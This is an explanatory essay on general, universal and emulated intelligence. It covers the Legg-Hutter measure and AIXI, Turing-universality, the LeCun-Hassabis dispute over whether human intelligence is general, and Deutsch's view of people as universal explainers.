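# Is human intelligence universal, and would an emulated human brain be generally intelligent?

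## What do general, universal and emulated intelligence mean?

People learn to drive, prove theorems and write software, though evolution can hardly have prepared them for these tasks. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that the human mind can in principle learn or explain anything. Others hold that it is a specialised product of evolution, and that it seems general to people because they rarely meet tasks they can't do. A further question is whether a computer that reproduced the working of a human brain would be generally intelligent.

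If humans are generally intelligent and a computer can reproduce what a human brain does, then a computer can be generally intelligent, but only in the sense that humans are. The emulated brain could learn anything if people can, but if people can learn only the kinds of things primate brains are good at, it would have the same limits, because copying a brain doesn't by itself add new abilities. Much therefore depends on what "general" means, and writers on both sides use the word loosely.

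### Human-level, general and universal intelligence

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) points out that this combines skill at particular tasks with breadth, and that breadth has to include learning, since nobody can list all the tasks in advance. In this sense, general intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, though how wide the range must be is part of the dispute.

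A machine has human-level intelligence if it matches a human at every task humans can do. One such task is a test the engineer Steve Wozniak proposed for robots, which is to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A machine with human-level intelligence may or may not be able to do tasks that humans can't.

A better example of general intelligence is learning to program a computer, which no human ancestor ever did. Chollet regards this ability to adapt to situations absent from human evolutionary history as a real and unusual feature of people. But he calls human cognition general only in a limited sense, because he means general across the tasks that fit within human experience. A machine could also be general without being human-level, if it learned a great variety of things but all of them rather worse than a person does.

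Universal intelligence is the ability to do well across all computable environments, which are those whose behaviour some program could generate. Legg and Hutter gave it a mathematical measure. Suppose the next colour of each pixel on a million-pixel screen depends, by a fixed rule, on a scattered set of a thousand others, and the task is to predict the next frame. A person would only ever see static, but a universally intelligent agent would eventually find the rule. Chollet uses "universality" more narrowly, to cover only the tasks that something could practically tackle within our universe, and he does not think it a reasonable goal for AI. Readers need to distinguish these senses to follow much of the public dispute between Yann LeCun, who calls human intelligence specialised, and Demis Hassabis, who calls it general.

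### Algorithms and Turing machines

Computer science has its own meaning for "universal", and people arguing about the mind often switch between the two meanings. The computer science meaning builds on the idea of an algorithm, which logicians call an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives four conditions for such a method: it consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it produces the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error; a person could carry it out with only pencil and paper; and it requires no insight or ingenuity from that person. Long multiplication meets these conditions, but "think of a good title" doesn't because it requires ingenuity.

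The English mathematician Alan Turing made this idea exact in 1936 with an imaginary device, now known as a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states. A table of rules fixes what happens next: given the current state and the symbol under the head, the machine writes a symbol, moves one square left or right, and enters a new state. Two rules are enough to print 0 and 1 alternately for ever:

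- In state A, write 0, move right and go to state B.
- In state B, write 1, move right and go to state A.

A machine with a slightly longer table can do arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* works through the sum 3 + 4 in steps that require no understanding of addition. Each number *n* is written as a row of *n* + 1 ones, with a single 0 between the two rows. The machine erases the leftmost 1, changes the 0 to a 1 to join the rows, and erases one more 1 from the left. Eight ones remain, which stand for 7.

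Turing also showed how to build one machine that can do the work of all the others. Its tape holds another machine's rule table, coded as a string of letters, and a record of that machine's tape, state and head position. The universal machine searches the table for the rule that fits the record, writes out the next record, and repeats. It does all of this by finding, comparing, copying and erasing marks.

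A system is Turing-universal if it can carry out any algorithm, given unlimited time and memory. Ordinary programming languages have this property, and so does a patient person with an endless supply of paper, who can follow any rule table by hand. Universal intelligence is a different property, because a Turing-universal system only has to run the program it is given, while someone facing an unfamiliar task has the harder job of finding a program.

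The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The main evidence is that logicians have defined an algorithm in many different ways and arrived at the same set of computable functions each time. Most writers think the thesis cannot be proved, though the philosopher Saul Kripke and a few others have argued that it can.

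The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a human being can do by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises philosophers of mind for mistaking it for a claim about every possible machine or physical system, which neither Church nor Turing made. The difference matters because a brain is a physical system, and nobody has shown that it works by rote. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, which shaped most later discussion of the subject, explicitly rely on the stronger "physical" Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system computes. They assume that brain activity is computable, but allow that some of it might not be, as long as this makes no difference to behaviour. They add that even if the computation is possible in principle, it may not be feasible in practice.

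Harvey Mudd College's *Turing Machines* describes a Turing machine as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, that controls an infinite tape. No real machine has infinite memory. With a tape of fixed length, the machine and its tape together form one large finite automaton. A computer with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ configurations, so without new input it must halt or begin to repeat itself within 2ⁿ steps. It also fails at some simple tasks once they get large enough. To check that every opening bracket in a string has a closing partner, a machine must count the brackets still open, and fixed memory limits how high it can count.

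Strictly, then, a laptop is a finite automaton, and so is an unaided brain if it has only finitely many distinguishable states. This limit hardly matters in practice for the laptop, because eight gigabytes of memory allow so many configurations that writing out their number would take about 19 billion digits, and the owner can always plug in another drive without changing the design. It is less clear whether the limit matters as little for a person with a notebook.

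### Kolmogorov complexity

Programs also provide a way to measure how much information an object contains. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Take two strings, each a million binary digits long:

- 01010101010101010101… and so on to the end
- 11000101110100011010… where each digit records the toss of a fair coin

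The instruction "print 01 half a million times" generates the alternating string and takes up at most a few hundred bits in most programming languages. The coin-toss string almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that lists all million digits, so its complexity is about a million bits.

"Almost certainly" follows from a counting argument. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than *n*. Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. Switching programming languages changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, which is the same for every string. No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Finding a short program shows that a string's complexity is low, but failing to find one proves little.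 The digits of π, for example, look random, but a short program prints them. Kolmogorov complexity is important to the question of whether one mind could hold a complete description of another.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that receive and send electrical signals. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a pulse lasting roughly a thousandth of a second, which travels along a thin fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron either more or less likely to fire. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain start at around 10¹⁴, more than a thousand for each neuron. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and neuroscientists generally think these changes are a large part of the physical basis of learning and memory.

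Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, alter how whole populations of neurons respond, often for much longer than a spike lasts. Dopamine and serotonin are familiar examples. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that researchers know of hundreds of such signals in the animals they study but have sensors for only a small fraction of them.

A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. According to Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains*, the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and that of the fruit fly has over 140,000. The number of neurons is a poor guide to intelligence. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that an elephant has 257 billion, three times as many as a human.

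A connectome also doesn't fully describe a brain. It shows which neurons connect, but usually not which receptors are at each synapse or which channels let electric charge through each cell's membrane. These receptors and channels help determine how strongly one neuron affects another. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) includes ion concentrations, receptor densities and chemical tags on proteins in the state of the network. One of the main open questions about emulation is how much of this detail a working copy would need.

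### Simulations, emulations and uploads

A simulation reproduces what a system does. An emulation also reproduces how the system does it, by passing through the same internal steps at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Let a system have an internal state *x* that changes from moment to moment by a rule *f*, depending on its inputs *I*, and let its outputs *O* depend on its state by a rule *g*:

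x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the original if it starts from a closely matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. The simulation is an emulation if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Applied strictly, this definition is too demanding for a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The emulation would still diverge from the original brain, but only as the brain's own behaviour might have varied because of that noise.

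Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report having no memory of it. Nobody has run this comparison, since no emulation of a human brain exists. The reasoning still seems sound, because a diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain.

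A whole-brain emulation, or "emulation" for short, is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's function from a scan of its structure. An upload is an emulation of a particular person's brain, meant to continue or copy that person's mind. An upload has to meet a higher standard than an emulation, although popular writing treats the two words as synonyms. One of the levels of success that Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish is a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity without resembling anyone in particular. That would be enough to settle whether an emulation can be generally intelligent. Keeping one individual's memories and skills would be a further achievement, and whether the result would be the same person is a separate philosophical problem.

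### Intelligence and consciousness

Intelligence, in all the senses above, concerns what a system can do, while consciousness concerns whether it experiences anything. Chess programs defeat grandmasters, though there is little reason to think they enjoy it, and a mouse can presumably feel pain but can't learn chess. Sandberg and Bostrom also separate the two. Their scheme gives subjective experience its own level, and they judge that an emulation could do a normal human job without anyone having to settle a strong metaphysical claim about minds.

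Whether human intelligence is universal and whether an emulated brain would be generally intelligent are questions about ability. Someone who is certain that no computer could feel anything can still think an emulation would learn algebra, hold a job and argue about philosophy as well as the person whose brain was copied.

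## What would a universal intelligence be, and could anything physical be one?

Scoring an agent across all computable environments requires deciding what counts as doing well in an environment and how much each environment should count. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) specifies both in a single equation. Because the equation is exact, mathematicians can prove things about it, and much of what they have proved is discouraging.

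### The Legg-Hutter measure

On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but a good player who notices that the coins are biased will switch.

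The agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ(A) = Σ 2^(−K(m)) × V(A, m), added up over every environment m in E

- A is the agent, meaning any rule that picks an action from the history so far. Its inner workings don't matter.
- E is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The cap keeps the sums finite. Environments can involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the odds.
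- V(A, m) is the total reward that A can expect in environment m.
- K(m) is the Kolmogorov complexity of m, in bits.
- 2^(−K(m)) is the weight of m. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score, which lies between 0 and 1.

The weights have to be uneven because there are infinitely many environments. Equal weights wouldn't help anyway, because the No Free Lunch theorem shows that every learning method performs equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

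Suppose there were two agents and only three environments, with made-up complexities much smaller than real ones. One agent, the specialist, plays excellent chess and does little else. The other, the generalist, learns simple patterns and plays chess badly.

| Environment gives reward for | K(m) | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pressing the same button every time | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
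| alternating between two buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| winning at chess | 8 | 1/256 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.0035, or about 0.041. The generalist scores 0.225 + 0.1 + 0.0004, or about 0.325. Perfect chess would raise the specialist's total by only 0.0004. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action.

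### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises the measure is called AIXI, and Hutter had described it some years before the measure itself. It works as follows:

1. Give every computable environment a starting probability in proportion to 2^(−K(m)).
2. After each observation and reward, raise the probability of the environments that predicted it and lower the probability of those that didn't.
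3. For every possible plan of action, work out the reward it would bring in each environment, and average these rewards using the current probabilities.
4. Take the first action of the best plan, then go back to step 2.

In the alternating-buttons environment, AIXI would soon put most of its probability on the short program "reward a change of button" and start alternating. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that AIXI's top score is no surprise, because the measure averages over environments in the same way that AIXI does.

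Even AIXI doesn't do well in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one, handing it over if the player says yes and keeping it if the player says no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes, but the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to that one. AIXI would presumably have learned the pattern and be shot, while a less intelligent player who hadn't learned it might survive.

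Every agent does badly in some computable environment. One such environment gives full reward forever if the agent opens with the action it is least likely to choose, and no reward ever if it opens with any other. The agent can expect at most half the available reward there. If universal intelligence meant doing well in every computable environment, nothing could have it, and the most an agent can achieve is the best weighted average performance across environments.

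No computer can run AIXI. To find the shortest program that fits its experience, AIXI would have to try all the shorter ones, and some of those never finish. No algorithm can always distinguish a program that will never finish from one that is slow. Even without this obstacle, the search would be too large to complete. *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues, 2012) puts the number of alternatives for a single image of over a million bits at far more than 10^100,000.

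A computable agent can still come as close as one likes to AIXI's score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. A table of AIXI's first *k* moves for every possible history is finite, so a computable agent can follow it, and if *k* is large enough, what happens afterwards hardly affects the score. But the theorem is not much help in building a machine, because the table grows exponentially with *k* and no algorithm can fill in tables of every length.

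Potapov and colleagues argue that working AI systems of their time had the opposite fault, because such systems ran at a reasonable speed but could represent only a restricted range of patterns. They propose starting from a universal learner and adding perception, planning, memory and attention as shortcuts that speed up its search without ruling out any pattern. They think natural perception already works this way and can learn "almost arbitrary regularities", but they cite no experiment for this. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the million-pixel screen whose rule no person would ever find.

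### Does it make sense to call one agent more universal than another?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A difference of a few bits hardly matters for a string of a million digits, but in their measure a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

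Suppose the reference machine in the toy case has chess as a built-in command, so the chess environment takes one bit to describe and the two button environments take five and six. The specialist now scores about 0.455 and the generalist about 0.091, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter conceded that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter showed that the effect can be severe. They start from any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions, such as "do nothing") and define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Then they choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that AIXI starts out almost certain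 of being in it. AIXI therefore follows the policy and never finds out whether deviating would really end its rewards. It will deviate only if it expects almost no reward from following the policy.

An AIXI of this kind, asked to predict binary digits, could forever follow a policy that gets one digit in three right, when tossing a coin would get half. Such AIXIs can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with an ordinary reference machine. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it.

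Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If one did, it would score higher whatever the weights, and we could still call it more universal. For any two agents that ever act differently, there is a computable environment that rewards the first and punishes the second, and another that does the reverse. So some reference machine ranks the first agent higher, and another ranks the second higher.

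Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these reference machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness that would exclude them. The obvious candidate requires that the machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other using a short translation program. But we would still need to decide which standard machine is natural, and the test may not exclude the rigged machines anyway. For example, a machine rigged so that AIXI obeys whenever it expects obedience to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

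Changing the agent works better than changing the reference machine, up to a point. AIXI gets stuck because it doesn't explore enough, so *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a restatement of the theory, recommends adding exploration. One agent that does this approaches the best possible average reward in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But Leike and Hutter note that it has to try actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap where every action leads to poor rewards, because no agent could do better from there.

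*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for how those environments are weighted. Without some principle of this kind, choosing the weights means choosing which tasks matter.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes that choice part of the definition. For Majumdar, a claim that a system is generally intelligent is neither true nor false until the speaker has specified a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance and a limit on resources. "Able to solve any problem" fails as a definition because some problems are uncomputable, and if the speaker excludes those, the definition depends entirely on which problems remain. Majumdar also rejects "human-level" because people differ greatly from one another and their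 abilities fit the narrow range of tasks that their surroundings and culture present.

The conclusion seems right, though it follows partly from Majumdar's definition of the term, which includes the distribution. Leike and Hutter's proof is more persuasive because it starts from a measure designed to avoid any such dependence. Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system no longer general. This matters less if generality is a matter of degree. A system that only just meets a requirement to pass 95 per cent of tasks will fail it if one per cent of the probability moves from tasks it passes to tasks it fails, but its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, will fall by at most 0.01.

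People may therefore be both very general over the tasks that come up in human life and hardly general at all over the full range of computable environments.

### Every predictor fails on some sequence

A physical system that falls short of AIXI could still be called universal if it eventually learned every pattern that a program can generate. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that no computable predictor can do even this. The predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s, predicting each digit before seeing it, and has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes.

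For any predictor, we can build a binary sequence that it gets wrong at every digit. We make the first digit the opposite of what the predictor predicts. We then show it that digit, make the second digit the opposite of its next prediction, and continue in the same way. The sequence is still computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each prediction. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

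A predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat gets every digit of 101010… wrong, though a child could continue that sequence. A more sophisticated predictor could learn it, but a different sequence would defeat that predictor. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the sequence generator can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess each digit and output the less likely one, so the predictor does no better than chance.

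Legg then shows that a predictor must have a complexity of at least about *n* bits to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits. The sequence that defeats a predictor is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, and if the predictor can learn all of these sequences, the one that defeats it must have a complexity of more than *n* bits. Some predictors that can learn them all are only slightly more complex than this minimum. A very simple program can learn some very complex sequences, such as a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros, but at any high level of complexity there are some it can't learn.

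The theorem is less restrictive than it appears, because it concerns the length of the predictor's program and ignores running time. Legg also describes one short program that learns every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, which covers any long sequence that a real machine could generate. It runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and checks which ones match the data. After 100 digits, a single prediction takes more than 10⁶⁰ steps. Any predictor fast enough to be useful is easier to defeat, because generating a sequence that defeats it takes hardly more work than making the predictions.

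Legg extends these limits to agents that act for rewards, because choosing an action requires predicting what it will lead to. The limits also apply to a brain if it is computable, as the physical Church-Turing thesis implies. Finite memory provides another argument that doesn't depend on that thesis. A very short program can generate the sequence 1 0 1 00 1 000 1 0000 1…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last. But a system with a fixed, finite number of internal states must repeat a state during a long enough run of zeros. If it has predicted the zeros correctly up to then, it will keep predicting zeros and miss the next 1.

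Therefore, no physical system, brain or machine, can be universal in the strict sense. We learn very little from this about how general people are, because the same proofs apply to a calculator, a person and any future computer.

### A test for people and a simple program

Legg and Hutter didn't know how a human would score on their measure. They expected people to exploit very simple environments, but noted that much of the brain specialises in processing information from the senses, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as people. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score as only asymptotically computable, which means nobody can calculate it exactly and makes a practical test hard to build.

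*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reports a simplified test of 20 people from a university department and of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. Each person and the program made 350 moves in total across seven worlds of three to nine cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved around each world in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones, and the players had to work out which was which. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so that the display didn't reveal which character was Good.

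Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, with an expected average of 0 for random play. People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). Both did worse when the characters' patterns were more complex, though the link was weaker for people.

The comparison favoured the program in some respects, because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose its settings by trying 400 combinations on randomly generated worlds, while the people had only the instructions. The experiment tested only 20 people, so it could have missed a modest difference. The worlds were also far from a fair sample of computable environments, since Good and Evil never reacted to anything the player did.

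Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that their test was probably not general enough to show the real gap between it and people. That is plausible, because Good and Evil repeated random sequences of moves, so apart from the repetition there was little structure to discover, and people's knowledge of the world was almost useless. The result is weak evidence that people lose much of their advantage over simple programs when a task has nothing in common with ordinary life.

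## Does the ability to follow any algorithm make the human mind general?

People can't be universal in Legg and Hutter's sense, but they can follow algorithms, and a device that can follow any algorithm can do everything a computer can. Several prominent defenders of human generality base their argument on this. It came up in a public argument between two leading AI researchers in December 2025.

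### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had objected to the phrase "artificial general intelligence" for some time. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him telling a Paris conference that the phrase was a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". He was ruder on The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, a podcast episode released on 15 December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports him saying there that people think of themselves as general but that this is "simply an illusion". His example was chess, which he thinks people play badly because they can't search enough possible moves or hold enough of them in memory.

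Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. He granted that Magnus Carlsen may not play perfect chess, but found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747 at all.

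LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He granted that a properly trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper was clearly Turing-universal, but said that person would be horribly inefficient at most computational problems. He compared this to a two-layer neural network, which can approximate any function in theory but would need an impractical number of units for almost every interesting one. He also offered a mathematical argument based on the number of possible functions of the signals in the optic nerve.

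The two men agree about what a person with unlimited paper could do, but disagree about whether it earns the word "general". LeCun went a little further in February 2026 as a co-author of *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, in which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) call it "far from an obvious fact" that human brains are even approximately Turing-universal. This is consistent with what LeCun had granted, because he was talking about a person with endless paper, and a brain alone has finite memory. They think the question misses the point anyway, because with finite memory, time and attention people can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

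### Turing's human computer

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing designed his machine by asking what such a person does. His paper "On Computable Numbers" describes someone working on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. This person can take in only a few symbols at a glance. Turing pointed out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The person also has only finitely many states of mind, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine what the person does next, so a finite table can list every case, and a machine can follow the table.

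Turing was arguing that a machine can do whatever the human computer can do by rote. The case for human generality runs the other way:

1. A person with pencil and paper can follow any finite list of exact instructions.
2. Every computation consists of following such a list.
3. So a person can carry out any computation, given enough time and paper.
4. Everything an intelligent being does is a computation.
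5. So a person can do anything that any intelligent being can do.

A person could almost certainly carry out any computation under these ideal conditions. Some universal Turing machines have fewer than 30 rules, and someone who memorised them could run any program. It is less certain that everything an intelligent being does is a computation, since that depends on the physical Church-Turing thesis, but LeCun and Hassabis don't disagree about that.

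However, the argument works just as well for things nobody considers intelligent. In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The game is Turing-universal on an unlimited grid. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Turing-universality isn't very difficult to achieve. It reports a 2021 proof that the transformer, the design behind most large language models, is also Turing-universal, even though these models have trouble keeping track of changing values as they run. The Game of Life could run an intelligent program laid out as a pattern of cells, but the intelligence would have come from whoever wrote the program.

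A person can also write programs. But Hassabis said that a general system can *learn* anything computable, which is a much stronger claim than saying it can *carry out* anything computable. Taken literally, the stronger claim is false. Legg proved that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence it never learns, however much time, memory and data it has. The proof also applies to people who change their methods when they fail, if they choose the new method in a computable way, because the old method, the new one and the switch between them together form one computable predictor.

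The claim is true if "learn" includes being taught the rule by someone who already knows it. Hassabis may have meant this, or only that brains can learn a great deal. But the comparison with Turing machines supports only the claim about carrying out instructions. Goldfeder and colleagues read him as saying that people can adapt to any computable task, given time and resources, and they deny it. If he meant that, they are right, and they could have argued this without appealing to finite resources.

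### What a person could compute in practice

Suppose that a calculation takes a trillion arithmetic steps. A person who did one step every second would need about 32,000 years without sleep, or 95,000 years at eight hours a day. A laptop that does a billion steps a second would finish in 17 minutes. With 30 steps to a page, the person's working would fill 33 billion pages. Turing's human computer also never makes mistakes, whereas someone who slipped once in every million steps would make a million errors, any of which could ruin the result.

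Quite ordinary problems need this many steps. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a given set of cities. A standard method from 1962 takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities, or about a trillion for 30 cities. Each extra city roughly doubles the work, so at 80 cities the same laptop would need more than ten times the age of the universe. Practical programs solve many larger cases by exploiting the layout of each map, but nobody has found a method guaranteed to avoid this growth.

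The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in his 2011 essay "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity" that philosophers are wrong to leave such matters to engineers. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem of size 100 takes 10,000 steps if the number grows as n², but about 10³⁰ if it grows as 2ⁿ.

One of Aaronson's examples is the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways, so a table that listed a sensible reply to everything the other person might have said so far would pass, though it would be far too big to fit in the observable universe. Anyone who thinks that no computer could pass must therefore be claiming that no computer could do it *efficiently*. Almost anything finite becomes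 possible with unlimited resources, so saying that a machine or a person could do it in principle is not very informative.

In 1952 Turing played chess against a colleague, Alick Glennie, by working through his own chess program on paper. He took about half an hour over each move and lost. With enough patience, a beginner could beat Carlsen the same way by following the instructions of a modern chess program. But if the program examined 100 million positions before moving and the beginner spent a minute on each, a single move would take 190 years. So people can play superhuman chess in Hassabis's "Turing Machine sense", but obviously not in the sense LeCun cares about.

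LeCun's sense seems more useful for comparing minds, since a billionfold difference in speed determines what each will ever do. But it doesn't follow that people are narrow. They noticed that they were slow at arithmetic and built machines to do it for them. This kind of invention, like the invention of chess that Hassabis mentions, is much better evidence for his side than his remark about Turing machines, because the Game of Life is also Turing-universal and has never invented anything.

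### Following the rules without understanding them

A clerk who spent 32,000 years on the 30-city problem would end up with a list of numbers and might not know that they described a route. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle based an argument on a similar case. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, using a rule book to choose which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones that come in. The rules are so good that people outside think he is fluent. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

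Neither side thinks the man understands Chinese, so we don't need to decide who is right about the system. If he can follow any set of rules without understanding what he is doing, then being able to carry out every computation doesn't make a person able to understand everything a computation could express.

People can also understand things that they can't compute. They can understand what it means for a route through 80 cities to be the shortest, and why that route is hard to find, with no prospect of finding it. In February 2026, LeCun told a summit in India that "we think we're general because we can only imagine problems we ourselves can understand", according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. If he meant problems that people can *solve*, he was mistaken, since mathematicians regularly state problems they can't solve and prove things about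 them. There might still be problems that nobody can even state, though no one could give an example of one.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be understood. For Deutsch, a good explanation is one that is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks said that winter comes because a bargain forces the goddess Persephone to spend part of each year in the underworld. This is a bad explanation because a different goddess with a different bargain would explain winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a good explanation because changing almost any detail would stop it from explaining the seasons.

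In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch divides the argument into hardware and software parts. On hardware, he says that brains are Turing-universal, so only speed and memory limit the programs they can run, and that technology can add both. He concedes that nobody could solve some travelling salesman problems within the age of the universe, but regards this as another limit of speed. Deutsch argues that even if an alien species had a special organ for concepts that humans lack, the organ could only be a computer of some kind. An artificial device could work out which signals the organ would send to the rest of the brain and send the same ones, giving a person fitted with it the aliens' ability.

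If this is all correct, a suitably altered person could run the alien program. But so could a suitably altered ape. Deutsch told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect. So the hardware argument doesn't distinguish people from apes. The human mind's generality depends on whether people can reach every explanation with the software they already have, or would need new software for some of them, as the ape does.

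Deutsch's main argument is that believing in something people could never explain is, in effect, believing in the supernatural. He says that if we accept a realm that only superhuman minds can understand, we need never have given up the myth of Persephone. Barnum's (2012) review of Deutsch's book, also titled *The Beginning of Infinity*, puts the argument in positive terms. All regularities in nature have explanations, so problems are solvable, and when we fail to solve one it is because we lack the necessary knowledge. Barnum found many of the book's arguments persuasive but its conclusions often sweeping. This conclusion does seem sweeping, because a regularity could have an explanation that people are unable to find.

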